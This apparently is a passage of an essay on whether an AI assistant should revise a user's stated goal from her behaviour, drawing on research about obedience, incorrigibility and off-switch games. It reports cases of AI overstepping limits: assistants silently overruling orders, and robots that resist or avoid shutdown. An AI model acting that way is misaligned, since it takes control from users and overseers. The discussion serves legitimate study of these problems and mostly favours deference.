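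The model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post or video, there is a probability q that her reflective side still wants another. There is also a probability p that the item hooks her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Each item that her reflective side wants is worth v on average, and each item costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. If she visits the platform at all, the averages are:

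Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If W is 1 and v is 2, a user who wants nine items on average and stops when she has had enough gets a net benefit of 9. Another user, who wants five but watches four more on impulse, gets a net benefit of 1. Both watch nine items on average, so the platform can't tell from that average which user it is serving well.

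Trying to increase viewing can make things worse. For the user who wants five items, raising p from 0 to 5/6 doubles her average session to ten items and reduces her benefit from 5 to 0. If p rises any further, she stops visiting, but until then the platform's figures would steadily improve.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to check. A platform can survey people after sessions of different lengths, or ask how much time they would like to spend and compare that with how much they spend. It can look at whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit, since the reflective side decides whether to visit. It can also insert a break and see how many people leave. They point out that interpreting these results still depends on assumptions about what a break does to people, which can't be derived from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the same limit for behaviour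 in general.

The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. That is plausible for someone who regrets her evening online, but less so for someone who enjoys cake and feels she ought to prefer toast. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend removing everything that appeals to impulse. In their example, a good host still serves chips, but refills the salad automatically and considers whether to refill the chips.

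The second premise can also fail because someone else produced the behaviour. Suppose Alice's brother makes half the bookings on her account and always takes the cheapest flight. In the earlier calculation, one deviation raised the probability that her goal is wrong from 20% to 71%. With her brother using the account, one cheap booking would raise it only to 31%.

### One act against a considered aim

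Even if Alice's words and behaviour come from the same wants, it isn't obvious which is better evidence of them. When she acts, she can see the real options and has to live with the result, whereas she may state a goal while imagining options that don't exist. But she can also take her time stating a goal, consider many situations at once and remember how she felt after earlier choices. If she has thought hard about her diet and then eats cake on her birthday, the cake is good evidence of what she wants to eat on birthdays but poor evidence of what she wants to eat the rest of the year.

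So the third premise is most plausible when it applies only to the situation in which she acted, and the correction should be equally narrow. The assistant could add an exception for birthdays and otherwise leave the goal unchanged. It should extend the exception only if she makes the same choice in other circumstances, or if the reason for the choice clearly applies elsewhere.

A single act can also conflict with other acts. Suppose Alice has booked the $9 flight on five trips and on the sixth tells her assistant to book the $1 flight. With the same three candidate rewards as before, equally likely at the start, and β at 0.1, the assistant is still 98% sure that she is time-minded. The $1 flight is 64 points worse under the time-minded reward, so an assistant that acts on its best estimate would ignore her order and book the $9 flight. She will be grateful if she clicked the wrong button,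 but if she is short of money this month, the assistant has overruled a deliberate decision about her own trip.

### Obeying orders or inferring wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when such disobedience helps. In its model, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot can obey or do something else. The person knows her true reward but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot knows only her orders and the features of each available action. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is how much more true reward it earns on average than a robot that always obeys.

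"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a robot's model is right, choosing the best action under its average estimate of the person's preference weights never does worse on average than obeying her. This robot always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake. As it learns, its advantage over an obedient robot approaches the maximum, and it eventually follows her orders only when they are the best ones.

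The possible gain depends on how careless the person is. If Alice is time-minded and orders flights with β at 0.1, her orders score about −21 on average. An assistant that knew her reward could gain about 3 points per trip by always booking the $9 flight, or about 19 if β were 0.01. But careless orders also reveal less about what she wants, so the assistant takes longer to learn enough to improve on them.

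These results assume a correct model. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than if they had obeyed. An assistant that doesn't record airports has this problem. When Alice orders the two-hour flight for $10, it sees a one-hour flight for $9 and books that instead, sending her to the airport she can't stand.

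Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. Robots with them were more obedient than they needed to be but still reached the maximum advantage in the end. Bobu and colleagues had warned that extra features make it easier for a wrong reward to explain a choice. This helps with obedience, because a robot that can find some reason for an order is more likely to carry it out.

Milli and colleagues also found reasons to prefer a simpler estimate that ignores prior beliefs and picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses it has two properties that the theoretically best robot lacks. It will follow the person's first order if any weights would make that order the best choice, and it chooses the same actions even when it misjudges how reliable she is, because changing β only rescales the weights.

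The rule about first orders lets the robot detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in the experiment) and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably missing a feature and it should go on obeying. Robots that used this test earned more than those that didn't when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

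The test works only in situations where an order can look unreasonable. Each of Alice's four usual flights is the best choice for some value she might place on an hour, so the assistant would pass the test however badly it had misunderstood her. The two-hour flight for $10 is more informative, because no sensible trade-off between money and time favours it. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

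That advice only partly settles Alice's case. If she books a flight herself, an obedient assistant leaves the booking in place. But it doesn't follow that the assistant should change her standing instruction, and obedience alone doesn't determine what it should book next time.

### Replies to the case for inference

Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these guarantees are weakest when people most need a machine to obey. In one of his examples, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has misplaced a minus sign, making the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if she tells it to shut down. If the action is disastrous in 5% of cases, the average result is negative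 however she behaves.

A robot with a built-in command to shut down when told to, whatever it has inferred, can earn 0.9 points on average in the same situation. This works only if the faulty robot can't avoid the point at which someone could switch it off. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified part that can override the rest of the machine, which should have no incentive to bypass it.

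He also shows how a robot could pass the trial period with a broken model. Suppose two one-hour flights leave from different airports and the robot's records treat them as the same flight. During the trial, it relays Alice's exact orders and correctly predicts each time that she will order "the one-hour flight". After the trial, it books the wrong one on every trip.

Later work on switching machines off has found more exceptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proposed that a robot should be uncertain about its objective and treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence about what the objective should be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether basing this kind of deference on inference is a feature or a bug. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working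 only if it is uncertain about what they want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain machine might still not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer.

The person and the machine can also know different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a machine that shares a perfectly rational person's aims sometimes still avoids being switched off, because it has information she lacks. Letting the two communicate a little can even make the machine defer less. If Alice's assistant knows that the $1 flight is about to be cancelled, it has a good reason to object to her booking. But she may find it hard to tell whether the assistant has good private information or a broken model.

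*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) is more favourable to machines that override commands. It uses the term "cooperative value negotiation" for overriding a command based on a model of the person's preferences. But negotiation requires giving the person a chance to answer, and a machine that silently replaces her order doesn't do that.

Jeon and colleagues, whose formula treats all these signals as evidence, concede that the fourth premise can fail. They write that a machine with a wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. The stated goal is then safer, even if imperfect, because its faults are written down where someone can find them.

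### Correcting, keeping or asking

The best argument for correcting the goal is that people state goals before they know what will happen. Booth and colleagues found that even trained researchers often get them wrong. If the assistant never learns from Alice's bookings, it will follow her stated goal even when that goes against what she wants, and she will have to correct it on every trip or anticipate every exception.

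The best argument for keeping the stated goal is that people set goals to change their behaviour. An assistant that infers Alice's goal from her lunches will start ordering cake, she will eat it because it is there, and the assistant will count each slice as further evidence that she wants cake. Keeping the goal avoids this loop. It also protects her from anyone who could change the assistant's view of her goals by influencing what she does, for example through advertising.

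Asking makes most sense when the assistant has no good reason to trust either source, which is when Krasheninnikov and colleagues want it to stay uncertain. But the answer depends on when and where the assistant asks. If it asks "Cake or toast?" with a cake on the table, she may answer on impulse, and if her friends are there, she may say what will impress them. It is better to ask her in private and in advance, with a question such as "When you've asked for toast and then want cake, what should I do?"

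Some facts about a case make one response clearly better:

| What the machine knows | Response it favours |
|---|---|
| She saw the real options for the first time when she acted | Correct the goal for similar situations |
| She makes the same choice in private, in advance and in different places | Correct the goal more generally |
| She predicted the lapse when she stated the goal | Keep it until she withdraws it |
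| She acted on impulse and regretted it afterwards | Keep it |
| The goal protects other people | Keep it and report the conflict to whoever set it |
| Someone else may have been using her account | Ask who acted |
| No reward in the model explains what she did | Follow her order this time, keep the goal and ask |
| A mistake would be expensive or permanent | Ask before acting |

When these facts support different choices, the assistant should usually decide based on how bad a mistake would be. If Alice is probably being careless but might have a good reason to want the $1 flight, the assistant can follow her order now by booking a refundable ticket and ask her about it later.

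### Who may change the goal

All four premises are about what Alice wants, and they could all be true even if she has no right to change the goal. Suppose her employer pays for her flights and tells the assistant to book the cheapest. If she keeps booking the $9 flight, her bookings clearly show that she values her time, but they are little evidence of what her employer wants. The assistant shouldn't change the policy on Alice's behalf, but it could tell the employer that its staff avoid nine-hour flights, and the employer might then change the policy.

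Jeon and colleagues recognise that adapting a machine to its users takes control away from its designers. They think this may be desirable for a robot in someone's home but not for a self-driving car, where designers might need to fix some constraints before the machine adapts. They also note that most systems affect several groups of people, and that combining their preferences ethically is an open problem.

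In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed division of authority for machines that refuse orders. A user could overrule a refusal that protects only herself, but not one that protects other people. If the order would damage the machine or make it less efficient, she could insist only in an emergency. She could also overrule a refusal based on legal or ethical grounds if she understands which rule the machine will break and accepts liability. For example, a passenger on the way to hospital might force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn.

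Slavkovik and colleagues make the proposal in a position paper and haven't tested it. It would also leave some hard cases to whoever classifies the risk. For example, the driver could insist on a rolling stop on an empty road if it were merely illegal, but not if it endangered other people. Musk and the regulator disagreed about whether rolling stops like this are dangerous.

The machine shouldn't automatically learn from an override of this kind. The passenger accepts liability for one U-turn. If the taxi learns that U-turns are acceptable, it will make them on later trips for passengers who never accepted liability. The machine should therefore record whether the override was an exception or a change to the rule, and who authorised it.

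Another way to divide authority is to set limits within which a machine may adapt. In November 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved a change Tesla had requested to its supervised driver-assistance software in Europe. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the software will exceed speed limits by at most 10%, down from 50%. On a road with a limit of 100 kilometres per hour, that lowers the maximum from 150 to 110. Under a cap like this, a car could still learn from its owner that she prefers to drive slowly or leave a larger gap. If she habitually drives at 130, the car can learn that about her too, but only the company and the regulator can decide whether it may do the same.
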